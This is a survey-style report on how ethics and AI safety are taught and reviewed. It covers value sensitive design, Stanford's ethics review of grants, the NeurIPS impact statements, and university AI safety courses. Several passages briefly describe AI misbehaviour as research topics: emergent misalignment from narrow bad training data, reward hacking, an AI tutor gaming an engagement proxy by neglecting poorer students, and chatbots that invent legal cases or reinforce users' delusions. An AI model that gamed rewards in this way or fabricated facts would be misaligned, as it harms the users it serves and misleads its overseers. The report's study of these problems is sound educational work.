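The survey treats a change of belief as progress, which is reasonable only if the original beliefs were wrong. The most disputed of these beliefs is that technology is neutral. CSTA's guide for writers of school standards, *Amplifying social impacts of computing standards reference materials for standards writers*, calls neutrality a myth to counter. Brey (2009) argues that technologies do embody values, but he also discusses several common objections.

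*Intro to Value Sensitive Design*, a set of Northeastern slides by Basl, Sandler and Wilson (2019), argues that all technologies reflect values because all technology involves design, all design involves choices, and all choices reflect values. If a value is anything people consider important, the conclusion is true but not very informative, since even a programmer's preference for a faster way to sort a list counts. If it means a moral value, the argument needs more support, because two programs might produce the same sorted list with no moral difference between them. A student could therefore reject the claim about all design and still see that software for screening families is not neutral.

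Friedman and her colleagues hold a more moderate view than the survey statement. They write that a screwdriver is good for turning screws and also works as a pry bar, but not as a pillow. Design makes some uses easier, and people decide how to use the result. A student who thinks users share the responsibility agrees with them, and would be wrong only to hold users solely responsible.

The belief that ethics comes later can be sensible if it means leaving the work to a specialist team, which might do it better than a junior programmer who makes hundreds of small choices a week and cannot examine the morality of each. The belief is much weaker as a reason to delay the work. If parents have stopped going to drug treatment because the county uses their records, they may not return when the county removes the records a year later.

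The belief about the law is the closest of the four to a plain error, because one legal but cruel design refutes it. But some students may mean that engineers should follow elected lawmakers on disputed questions rather than impose their own morality. That is a serious position about who should decide, and the survey could not separate it from the claim that everything legal is right.

The survey did not really measure the belief in technical fixes. The researchers asked whether designers need experts from other disciplines, and a student could say yes while still expecting those experts to help find a technical solution. They had reworded their claims so that students would not just recognise statements from class, but the new wording of this claim was too far from the original.

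A teacher could treat neutrality as a question instead. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Exploring Values in Computer Science* describes a class that began with reasons to think computer science is neutral. Students then reassessed those reasons by considering natural events, simple objects and finally the dashboard of a Tesla. The exercise still leads towards one answer, but students hear the case for neutrality first. An exam could ask them to defend the view they reject, which would reveal more than a rise from 3.87 to 4.21.

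### Whose values count

Critics of value sensitive design say that it has no principled way to decide whose values should count. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote the philosopher Manders-Huits, who objects that the method cannot separate genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". If 80% of a county's residents wanted officials to visit every family on benefits, a survey would show that they wanted the visits, but not that the visits were fair. Magnani's students face the same problem when they discuss the Moral Machine.

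Choosing whom to listen to also requires a moral judgment. Basl and colleagues tell students to ignore stakeholders whose goals are illegal or unethical, such as dictators who want to spy on everyone. This rule is easy to accept for a dictator or a parent who wants to hide abuse, but harder to apply to a parent who wants the office to stay away because she distrusts it. Friedman, Hendry and Borning ask designers to explain why they included some groups and not others, so an outsider can at least challenge the choice.

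Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that designers adopt an ethical theory and say which one. They recommend theories, such as the principles of medical ethics, that lie between grand principles and individual cases, because people who disagree about moral philosophy can often accept them. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* offers a version of this proposal based on the capability approach, in which the measure of a society is what people are actually able to do and be.

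A theory of this kind would help with the survey about families on benefits, because designers could reject the majority's wish as unfair. It would help less with the conflict over treatment records. Medical ethics includes both respect for a parent's autonomy and protection of a child from harm, but these principles don't determine how much privacy to give up to protect six children. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people rank such principles differently.

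Some defenders reply that the method was never supposed to settle these questions. Basl and colleagues tell students that it is not a moral framework and does not determine what they should decide. Others accept much of the criticism. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) includes the role of ethical theory in its list of open problems. In response to the charge that the founders had raised their own chosen values above others, the paper states that they offered these values as examples and not as an official set.

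Another problem on the list is power, since many projects have assumed that the organisation in charge would support the right decision. If the county wants the software mainly to cut staff, a careful stakeholder analysis may have no effect on what it buys. The workshop's participants also wanted better evaluation. Early projects counted as successes because they showed that designers could take account of values at all, and researchers had published few failures to learn from.

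Friedman, Hendry and Borning answer such worries with the motto "progress, not perfection". That is a good reply for the method's early steps. A team that lists investigated parents and talks to them will notice problems that a team of programmers would miss, whichever moral theory is correct. The criticism is more damaging at the end, when someone must choose between the parents and the children. Northeastern's assignment mostly covers the early steps, so the missing theory matters less there than in a county office.

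### Recent uses in AI

Researchers continue to apply the method, or parts of it, to new kinds of AI. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), the researchers did a stakeholder analysis before the interviews. They identified people who work with AI design tools as direct stakeholders, and people whom the resulting designs might affect as indirect stakeholders. They used the value conflicts they expected as interview prompts but did not count their own analysis as evidence, which is a sensible precaution for students to take too.

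Other projects deal with more personal subjects. *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (2025) uses participatory design, in which a product's intended users help design it. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) examines how AI could help or hinder someone who is praying. A designer who thought only about convenience might have the software write the whole prayer, though for many believers finding the words is part of praying.

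*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) is about system prompts, the instructions a company gives its chatbot, which users normally don't see. Participants received a list of thirteen values, such as privacy and accountability, and chose up to five that mattered most for each of three topics in the prompts. They explained their choices and later rated all thirteen values. A fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but it may lead people to overlook values that aren't on it.

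The researchers wanted to hear from users because companies usually leave them out of these decisions. Users are direct stakeholders, but a chatbot's instructions also affect indirect ones, such as a tenant whose landlord has the chatbot write an eviction letter. A survey of users would reach that tenant only by chance.

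## Teaching working researchers through review: Stanford and NeurIPS

Many AI researchers finished their coursework before modules like Northeastern's existed, and few will go back to take one. But they still apply for grants and submit papers, and funders and conferences can require them to consider whom their work might harm when they do. In 2020, Stanford University began requiring this of researchers who wanted certain grants. The same year, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required it of everyone who submitted a paper.

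### What ordinary ethics boards leave out

American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs) to protect the people who take part in studies. These boards grew out of the reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Under federal rules, which Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team tests a stress sensor on volunteers, the IRB will check that the volunteers consented, but it won't ask what employers might do with the finished sensor. A team that works only on an algorithm may not need IRB approval.

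In an email about a rejected grant application, the philosopher Debra Satz wrote that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that her remark put into words an uncertainty he had felt throughout his career. He, Satz and two other colleagues developed her point into the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

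### How Stanford's review works

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process, which began with grants from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants add a statement of at least a page to their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name a principle that everyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their design follows it. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. A team building a health care algorithm, for example, might argue that all such algorithms need testing for bias against under-represented groups, and then describe the data it will collect to do so.

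HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, including one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline, such as history, philosophy or medicine. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write anonymous comments. Applicants see the comments but not the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. Projects that cause little concern can go ahead, but the other applicants must reply in writing, and the panel may respond again or ask for a meeting. HAI releases the money only when this exchange is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

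In one of the larger projects, six professors planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the data would include students from different backgrounds. It also noticed that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term could raise its score by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting poorer students, who drop out more often. This is a problem of value alignment, because engagement is a flawed proxy for helping students. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity, but it still had to solve the problem with the reward.

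The team with the stress sensor had written only that it would take privacy seriously. After a meeting, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what would happen once a company sold the sensor. They finally agreed that every paper from the project would describe the sensor's privacy features and why they matter. The panel accepted this, though an employer who later buys such a sensor can ignore the papers.

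### Results from the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It required a reply from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones. Three of the small projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and his colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 answered. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those who had been through a further round. The 58% figure is imprecise because so few people answered. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, give a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review changed nothing in the 12 projects whose lead researchers did not answer, the share for all 35 would be closer to 40%.

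Interviews with 16 researchers give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Only four could name a concrete change. One of them, who was studying well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy the main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change, and the remaining researcher had already collected the data the panel asked about.

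This evidence is self-reported, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes before the review. A few had applied for the grant because it included an ethics review. The panel's comments are better evidence of skill. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that the applicants had missed. Applicants most often wrote about who was missing from their data, while panel members most often raised harm to particular groups. The panel suggested ways to reduce a risk on only six projects. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

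### The review since 2021

The scheme has continued to grow. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. The most common risks were bias (in 80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Applicants now fill in a template with questions such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

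The letter's best example of learning comes from a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised from the examples in the template that somebody could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

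Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria for about 25 grants of up to $75,000. Stanford EST Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) reports that several major technology companies were using the review as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service was learning from it. It doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't tell how closely they copied the review. The Stanford Daily describes a mock review in a course on designing AI that lets students practise before they need a grant.

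The letter describes the review as coaching that may have a lasting effect on how researchers work, but it does not measure that effect. The organisers could look for it in their records, since they already classify the risks and remedies in every proposal. If researchers learn from the panel, their second application should include the kinds of risk they missed in their first. The organisers would need to compare returning applicants with first-time applicants using the same template, because the template alone now prompts people to think of common risks.

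### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

NeurIPS asked authors for a statement of the "potential broader impact" of their work, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their paper was very theoretical. The organisers gave little guidance on what a good statement should contain. They said reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement but could reject one on ethical grounds, which left authors unsure how much the statement mattered.

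Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

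Words like "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words like "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, because a sentence about helping hospitals counts as neither. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found the same tendency. Some authors listed only benefits, and others ended with a brief warning, for example that any method of this kind might have military uses. Efficiency was the most common topic (30%), often with no explanation of who would benefit. Bias or fairness appeared in 24% of statements, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in 6%.

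Researchers may have emphasized benefits over harms partly out of habit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders usually ask about "impact" in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Researchers who had written many grant applications may have assumed that NeurIPS wanted the same.

Both teams cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Some who supported the requirement said thinking the question through was the most valuable part, so a researcher who wrote a short statement may still have learned something.

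### The checklist, and the rules in 2026

The conference dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The organisers introduced a checklist that included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. It also covered other matters, such as whether others could reproduce the results.

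NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers. Authors don't have to write a section on broader impacts, but they should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. The discussion must now fit within the page limit, so it takes space from technical results. Answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms.

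NeurIPS reviewers can flag a paper that may violate the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can respond. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can. This depends on the ordinary reviewers noticing problems, and *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) acknowledges that they will miss some. For 2026, NeurIPS also requires anyone submitting a dataset to include standardised information about its responsible use.

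### Feedback against reach

| | Stanford's review | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | NeurIPS checklist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the grant begins | When the paper is ready | When the paper is ready |
| What researchers write | About a page on risks and what they will do about them | A statement of any length | Answers to set questions |
| Who gives feedback | At least two panel members, on every proposal | Ethics reviewers, on flagged papers | Ethics reviewers, on flagged papers |

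Stanford's review is much closer to teaching than the NeurIPS version. Researchers try to find the risks, learn what they missed and often have time to change their plans. Most NeurIPS authors in 2020 got no feedback on what they wrote, like the Harvard student whose ethics essay nobody marked. They had also finished their experiments, so if they had a new concern about the data, they could add a paragraph about it but could rarely change the data.

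Effort is only part of the difference. One engineer at Stanford described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology, about as long as many NeurIPS authors spent. But the Stanford team knew that a panel would read the result and did not want to look careless.

NeurIPS reaches far more people. Having two readers comment on each of the 1,898 papers accepted in 2020 would have required 3,796 sets of comments, not counting rejected papers. The conference has tried using software to provide feedback with less human effort. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model commented on authors' checklist answers. Its suggestions on ethics included assessing the effects on society and adding a broader impact statement. Such general advice could help an author who had forgotten to consider ethics,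 but it is less useful than the panel's point about which students the AI tutors would neglect.

Nobody has directly compared the two approaches. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, so it could send a random sample of papers to ethics reviewers and compare how authors inside and outside the sample discuss harm in their next papers.

### Box-ticking, burden and blocked research

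Critics called ethics review box-ticking long before either scheme existed. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that some researchers see approval as a hurdle to clear before the real work. The two-word statements at NeurIPS fit this description. At Stanford, too, one engineer described the last round of replies in the review as "busy work" that was never going to change the research.

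A panel that listens can reduce the problem. One panel asked a researcher how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level change more, and the panel accepted the answer. The researcher said that being told to fill in the box anyway would have made the exchange feel like bureaucracy. i2Insights (2026) draws a similar contrast between ethics review as oversight, which can lead researchers to comply without engaging, and review as repeated feedback, which needs sustained investment.

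The burden on applicants seems modest. None of those interviewed at Stanford wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they had no time for a longer process. Many asked for more guidance, but the organisers suspected that many of them had not read the existing guidance. The burden on reviewers is a bigger obstacle for other universities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that many research ethics committees lack the resources and training to deal with AI, and that members often work unpaid. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that an initial check by staff could halve the number of proposals that professors need to read.

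Some researchers fear that review will block valuable work. One engineer argued that ethical concerns about a technology can make it more important to study. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, but the panel supported every proposal in the first year, so there is no evidence so far that the review has stopped research. It could still have discouraged people from applying. The organisers reply that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. They accept that this answer would be weaker if many funders adopted the same review, and they propose publishing the principles that panels use.

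### Guessing at distant effects

Several NeurIPS authors wrote that nobody could foresee the consequences of purely theoretical work. They are probably right about a new proof in optimisation, and speculating about its consequences would teach them little. The argument is less convincing for general-purpose systems. GPT-3 had no single intended use, yet its paper discussed many possible consequences. Stanford's applicants also don't have to predict what will happen. The chemistry team could not know whether anyone would misuse its tool, but it could see how someone might and plan safeguards.

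Any review before the research begins will miss some harms. Dawson and colleagues therefore recommend a second review afterwards, when researchers can compare what they expected with what happened. The second review would also teach researchers, because people rarely get better at predicting without learning how their earlier predictions turned out. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for grant holders to update the panel in their annual reports. HAI's 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact and future plans, but does not explicitly require researchers to say whether they kept the promises in their ESR statements.

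## University courses on AI safety: Harvard and Shibaura

A term-long course gives students time to test AI systems themselves, which an ethics module or a grant review rarely does. Many courses on AI safety are graduate electives, so they reach far fewer people than Russell's plan would, which is to teach alignment in every introductory AI course. Harvard's course asks students to reproduce published research and run their own experiments. A course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo covers many of the same topics without any programming.

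### How Harvard chose its students

Boaz Barak, who works part-time as a Harvard professor and part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, first taught CS 2881R in autumn 2025. In a public *Call for suggestions*, he listed malfunction, misuse, bias, surveillance, arms races and loss of control among the dangers he wanted to cover. He also asked what lessons from fields such as aviation and drug safety could apply to AI.

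His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) said the course would focus particularly on measurement and scale. Safety is hard to measure because it can depend on a system's worst behaviour rather than its average, and because behaviour such as "cheating" is hard to define. Scale matters because AI systems keep growing, so students should ask whether each danger and each remedy gets better or worse with size. For example, a person can check every answer from a system that writes 50 a day, but not from one that writes 50 million.

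The course had 65 students, and 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak limited enrolment to keep discussion workable and because computing power was short. To apply, students from Harvard and MIT had to complete "Homework Zero" by early August, and they could receive up to $40 towards their computing costs.

The homework was to reproduce a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security flaws, could lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Barak's staff considered applicants' scores on this task along with their interest and background.

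Homework Zero is a sensible entrance test because it resembles the work of the course. But it also means the class began with people who could already run such an experiment and had spent part of their summer on one, so their results don't show how the course would affect an average computer science student.

### Experiments and final papers

The class met once a week for almost three hours. The course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists 13 sessions on topics including how companies train language models, security, deception, interpretability, economic effects, emotional reliance on chatbots and military uses. Students read papers in advance and commented on them online, so Barak could see what had confused them before he lectured.

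In most weeks a few volunteers also presented a small experiment. The page's suggestion for the lecture on training is a program that puts "You are" and the name of a notable person in front of each test question. The program tries some names from a list of 10,000, becomes more likely to pick those that come with higher scores, and repeats. This very small example of reinforcement learning shows students that such a program will settle on whatever raises the score, even if nobody can explain why a particular name helps.

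Barak had worried that groups would not have enough time for these experiments, but in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (September 2025) he says they went better than he had feared. He also thinks students benefit from hearing about failed attempts, since researchers usually present only the finished product.

The graded work was a mini-project and a final project, mostly in groups of two to four. For the mini-project, students reproduced a result from one of five suggested papers and then changed something, such as the model or the data. Reproducing a published graph is hard, but a marker can easily compare the result with the original. Because students also had to make a change, they could not just run somebody else's code. Harvard encouraged them to use AI tools and expected more ambitious work as a result. But as coding tools improve, it will get harder to tell from a reproduced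 graph how much a student understood.

For the final project, students wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19 papers. One group tested five language models on drafting civil complaints for people without a lawyer. The models generally stated enough facts to support a claim, but they relied on cases that did not exist, at rates from 5% to over 30%. Another group reproduced a study of chatbots that reinforce users' delusions and compared three ways to prevent this. All three helped, and the best reduced the confirmation of delusions by 47%.

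A third group tested a claim by the AI company Anthropic that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. The students reproduced the effect in a much smaller model, which named the concept 20% of the time, but small changes to the prompt could make the effect disappear. The model was better at judging how strongly the students had inserted the concept, with up to 70% accuracy. Replications like this are useful beyond the classroom because they show how well a company's result holds on other models.

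These papers are better evidence of skill than anything students say about themselves, because outsiders can read them and check the results. They are weaker evidence that the course taught the skill, because the students had already reproduced a research result to get in, and nobody marked their work by the same standard in both September and December.

### What the students thought of it

The official evaluation by Harvard (2025) asked students to rate the course from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

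| | Course average | Department average | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 4.43 | 3.99 | 35 |
| Materials | 4.41 | 4.13 | 34 |
| Assignments | 4.19 | 3.79 | 32 |
| Feedback on students' work | 3.59 | 3.68 | 32 |

Only 35 of the 65 students gave an overall rating. The other 30 would have had to average about 3.5 to bring the course down to the department's level, so most of the class probably liked it. The comparison slightly favors the course, though, because its students had competed for their places, while many of the department's other courses are required.

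Feedback got the lowest rating in the table, and 9 of the 32 students called it fair or unsatisfactory. The rating differed from the department's average by only 0.09, which is too little to mean much with so few answers. The comments are more useful. Some students said they received barely any feedback on their projects, while others found theirs thorough. Several complained that the staff had announced the projects late and spread information over too many websites. The final projects began in early November and were due a month later, which left little time to act on any feedback.

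Students also disagreed with the balance between technical work and discussion. They spent about five and a half hours a week on the course outside class, and only 5 of 32 found it difficult. Several wanted problem sets or more technical lectures, and one called the course "Fake, but in an interesting way". Barak wrote in September that students might learn less if the lectures became too philosophical. He described the course as a "tasting menu" and was not sure he wanted to change that.

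One student made a more serious criticism, that the course took the AI industry's safety work "as gospel". The student thought much of that work was speculative and wanted the whole class to argue about it, including with the guest speakers. The student also thought that posting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversy.

Of the 29 students who answered, 27 agreed that they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students can feel comfortable because they mostly agree with each other, so this figure doesn't settle whether the class questioned the industry enough, and the choice of speakers is better evidence.

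### An instructor who works for OpenAI

Barak used the course page to tell students about his job at OpenAI. He promised to discuss models from several companies and invited anyone with concerns to contact him, the staff or the school's administration. He also said he would be glad to see graduates work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

In his September post, Barak was less sure how well he was handling the conflict. He wanted a range of speakers but found it easier to get people from OpenAI, and he knew its methods better than other companies'. One reader was surprised, because other AI safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field, and suggested emailing more strangers. Barak replied with a list of seven guests from outside OpenAI. He added that he had a better idea of which OpenAI colleagues would suit the course, and that he wanted coherent lectures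 rather than a series of outsiders' "canned talks".

Barak invited guests from outside OpenAI, his own employer, but most came from AI companies. The course page names ten guests: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and two from the independent research groups Redwood Research and Apollo Research. In his reply, Barak adds one from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. Eight of the eleven worked for companies whose products the class was studying. An OpenAI employee spoke about content policies, and OpenAI's chief economist spoke about AI's effects on jobs and inequality.

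This doesn't mean the guests misled anyone. Company researchers know things about the largest models that few professors can find out, and students often named the guest lectures as the best part of the course. The greater risk is that some questions never come up, because someone who trains models for a living can explain well how to make the training safer but is less likely to argue that the company should stop training them.

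In one session, the students wrote their own model specifications, which are documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Barak wrote that the discussion might affect how he thinks about future changes to the model specification, so a few dozen students may have slightly influenced how a widely used product behaves.

Companies also support these courses with computing power. One Harvard student mentioned credits for using OpenAI's models. The AI company Thinking Machines gave UC San Diego students access to Tinker, its service for training models, according to the university's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025). The university says the sponsorship does not influence content or grades.

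That promise covers direct interference, but students may still choose the projects that a free tool makes easy. Refusing the help, however, would cost money. Harvard's final-project groups could each claim up to about $500 for computing, which many universities could not afford for a whole class.

### Princeton's debates

A professor with industry ties can assign someone the role of critic. Peter Henderson did this for every paper debated in *COS 598A*, a seminar he taught at Princeton in spring 2025.

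Each panel had one presenter, two proponents and two critics. The presenter explained the paper in eight minutes or less. The proponents then argued for it as if they were reviewers who wanted a conference to accept it, and the critics argued against it. Critics had to make specific objections, such as naming a missing experiment rather than just calling the experiments unconvincing. The proponents answered, and then everyone joined in. Each student took part in two debates, which together counted for 35% of the grade.

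The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate, on the kind of scale that conference reviewers use, and Henderson's staff shared both sets of scores. This arrangement would address much of the Harvard student's complaint, because critics are assigned their role and don't have to volunteer to attack a famous laboratory's paper.

In March 2025 Barak visited the seminar to present deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The papers suggested for debate that day covered other subjects, such as military decisions and child-welfare screening, so students may never have had to argue against deliberative alignment.

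The scores measure whether a debate changed students' minds, but not whether they ended up closer to the truth. Henderson could test this by including a few older papers with flaws that later research exposed, and checking whether the student critics found those flaws.

### Harvard's second year

The course ran again in autumn 2026, and Barak (2026) has published students' notes on the first six lectures. Some of the guests were more independent this time. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones took the session on economics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now one of the industry's best-known critics, discussed how AI might speed up its own development, in a lecture that moved from sixth to fourth in the schedule.

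The industry is still well represented. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic returned, this time to discuss what AI can do in cyberattacks and defence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

Barak still posts lecture videos online. The student's objection to the cameras was reasonable, but the recordings let people at other universities use the course. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that several universities share, includes notes from Barak's course and from courses at Toronto and Cornell in its readings.

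Harvard produced its report on the first class in late December 2025, so comparable ratings for the second class should follow soon after the term ends. The answers on feedback will be worth checking because Barak's staff now have a year of experience and could announce the projects earlier.

### Shibaura's course without programming

*Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a course for people who already use AI tools but have little vocabulary for describing how the tools fail. It drew students from master's and doctoral programmes in science and engineering, as well as some exchange students, including undergraduates. In 2024, 35 students took the course, divided into seven groups.

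The course lasted seven weeks, with a three-and-a-half-hour session each Wednesday morning. A typical session had 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, an hour of group work and half an hour of short presentations. The first weeks covered machine learning and generative models. Later weeks covered alignment, methods for inspecting and steering models, governance, and corrigibility, meaning a system's tendency to let people correct it.

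Students wrote no code and, unlike those at Harvard, planned tests without running them. In the fourth week, each group chose a real kind of failure, such as a chatbot that invents facts, and outlined how to test for it and reduce it. The final project was a longer plan that named the people at risk, the tests, the result that would count as success and the reasons for each remedy. For instance, a group that chose the hiring software could propose sending it pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and decide in advance how large a gap in interview rates is too large.

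That last step can show students that their test was too easy, which they may never discover if they only write the plan. Karvonen and Marks found in their résumé tests that a model can pass a simple test and fail once the prompt includes realistic details. Shibaura's format, on the other hand, is open to people who can't program. Some of them will later decide whether an organisation buys an AI system, and they would need to judge a test more often than run one.

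The university surveyed the class at the end and received 19 usable answers. Sixteen students (84%) said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The survey was voluntary, and those 16 students made up only 46% of the class.

The answers to the other questions about learning make the result harder to interpret. Sixteen of the 19 also reported at least some achievement in machine learning fundamentals, and 16 did so for knowledge of AI's applications. Two answered "not at all" on each question. Phan and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that teaching capabilities alongside safety worked. But students may instead have been giving their general opinion of the course in all three answers. It's hard to know without the individual answers, but a short test of each subject would have shown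 which explanation was right.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge the main limits. The survey relied on self-reports, they gave no test before or after the course, and nobody marked the final reports blind. They plan to add tests before and after the course and blind marking. They also plan short demonstrations by the instructor, such as a quick check of how a model fails, because several students had asked for something more technical. Others wanted fewer guest talks and more time for discussion, much as at Harvard.

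One group turned its project into a paper, which was accepted in 2025 by a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. This shows that a course without programming can lead to research, at least for a group that keeps working afterwards.

### How other courses compare

Phan and colleagues also compared courses elsewhere, using public syllabuses. They rated how much technical practice each included, such as testing a model for bias or reproducing a research paper. A rating of "Yes" means the practice is required and substantial.

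| Course | Students | Main work | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Undergraduates | Assignments, final project | Yes |
| Princeton COS 597Q | Undergraduates and graduates | Readings, presentations, final talk | Limited |
| Berkeley, Intro to AI Safety | Undergraduates, with student teachers | Readings, two or three small projects | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Graduates | Assignments, projects | Yes |
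| BlueDot Impact | Open groups outside universities | Group readings, projects with mentors | Partial |
| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Short intensive course | Workshops, presentations, a paper | Limited |

They conclude that Japanese courses tend to teach ethics and general knowledge of AI, and give students less practice in testing systems. That may well be right, but the individual ratings are rough. For example, their text says students in COS 597Q, a different Princeton course from Henderson's, did coding projects that reproduced or extended safety papers, which doesn't fit the rating "Limited".

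Stanford's rating, by contrast, may be too high. The CS120 syllabus from Stanford (2024) covers human preferences, robustness, interpretability and supervising advanced AI, with a quiz every week. But the final project, worth a third of the grade, could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so a student could choose one with no technical practice. Phan and colleagues left their own course out of the table, and by their definition it would probably not earn a "Yes" either.

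The less formal courses are easier to copy. Undergraduates run the Berkeley course for other undergraduates, and it includes a few small coding projects. BlueDot Impact teaches alignment and governance to groups that meet outside any degree, and the amount of technical work depends on the subject each group chooses. Students elsewhere can borrow its materials. A student in Christchurch, New Zealand, used them to run an eight-week course for about nine people, and describes the work in *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew*.

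A student-run reading group at MIT requires even less work. It also lasts eight weeks, and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) says participants have no work to do between meetings. That probably attracts more people than Homework Zero would, but it leaves little chance to find out whether they can use what they have discussed.

Some newer graduate courses are more mathematical. The University of Pennsylvania's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which Aaron Roth is teaching in autumn 2026, covers the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so at least one university now teaches the core of Russell's approach in detail. The course also discusses the objection that people have different values, starting with what happens when a company trains a model on many people's ratings.

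Suppose three people rank three possible answers from a chatbot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| Chloe | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Two of the three prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious answer to the short one. Whichever answer the company chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. The course then covers Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A student who works through this will understand, without a philosophy lecture, why "align it with what people want" is an incomplete instruction.

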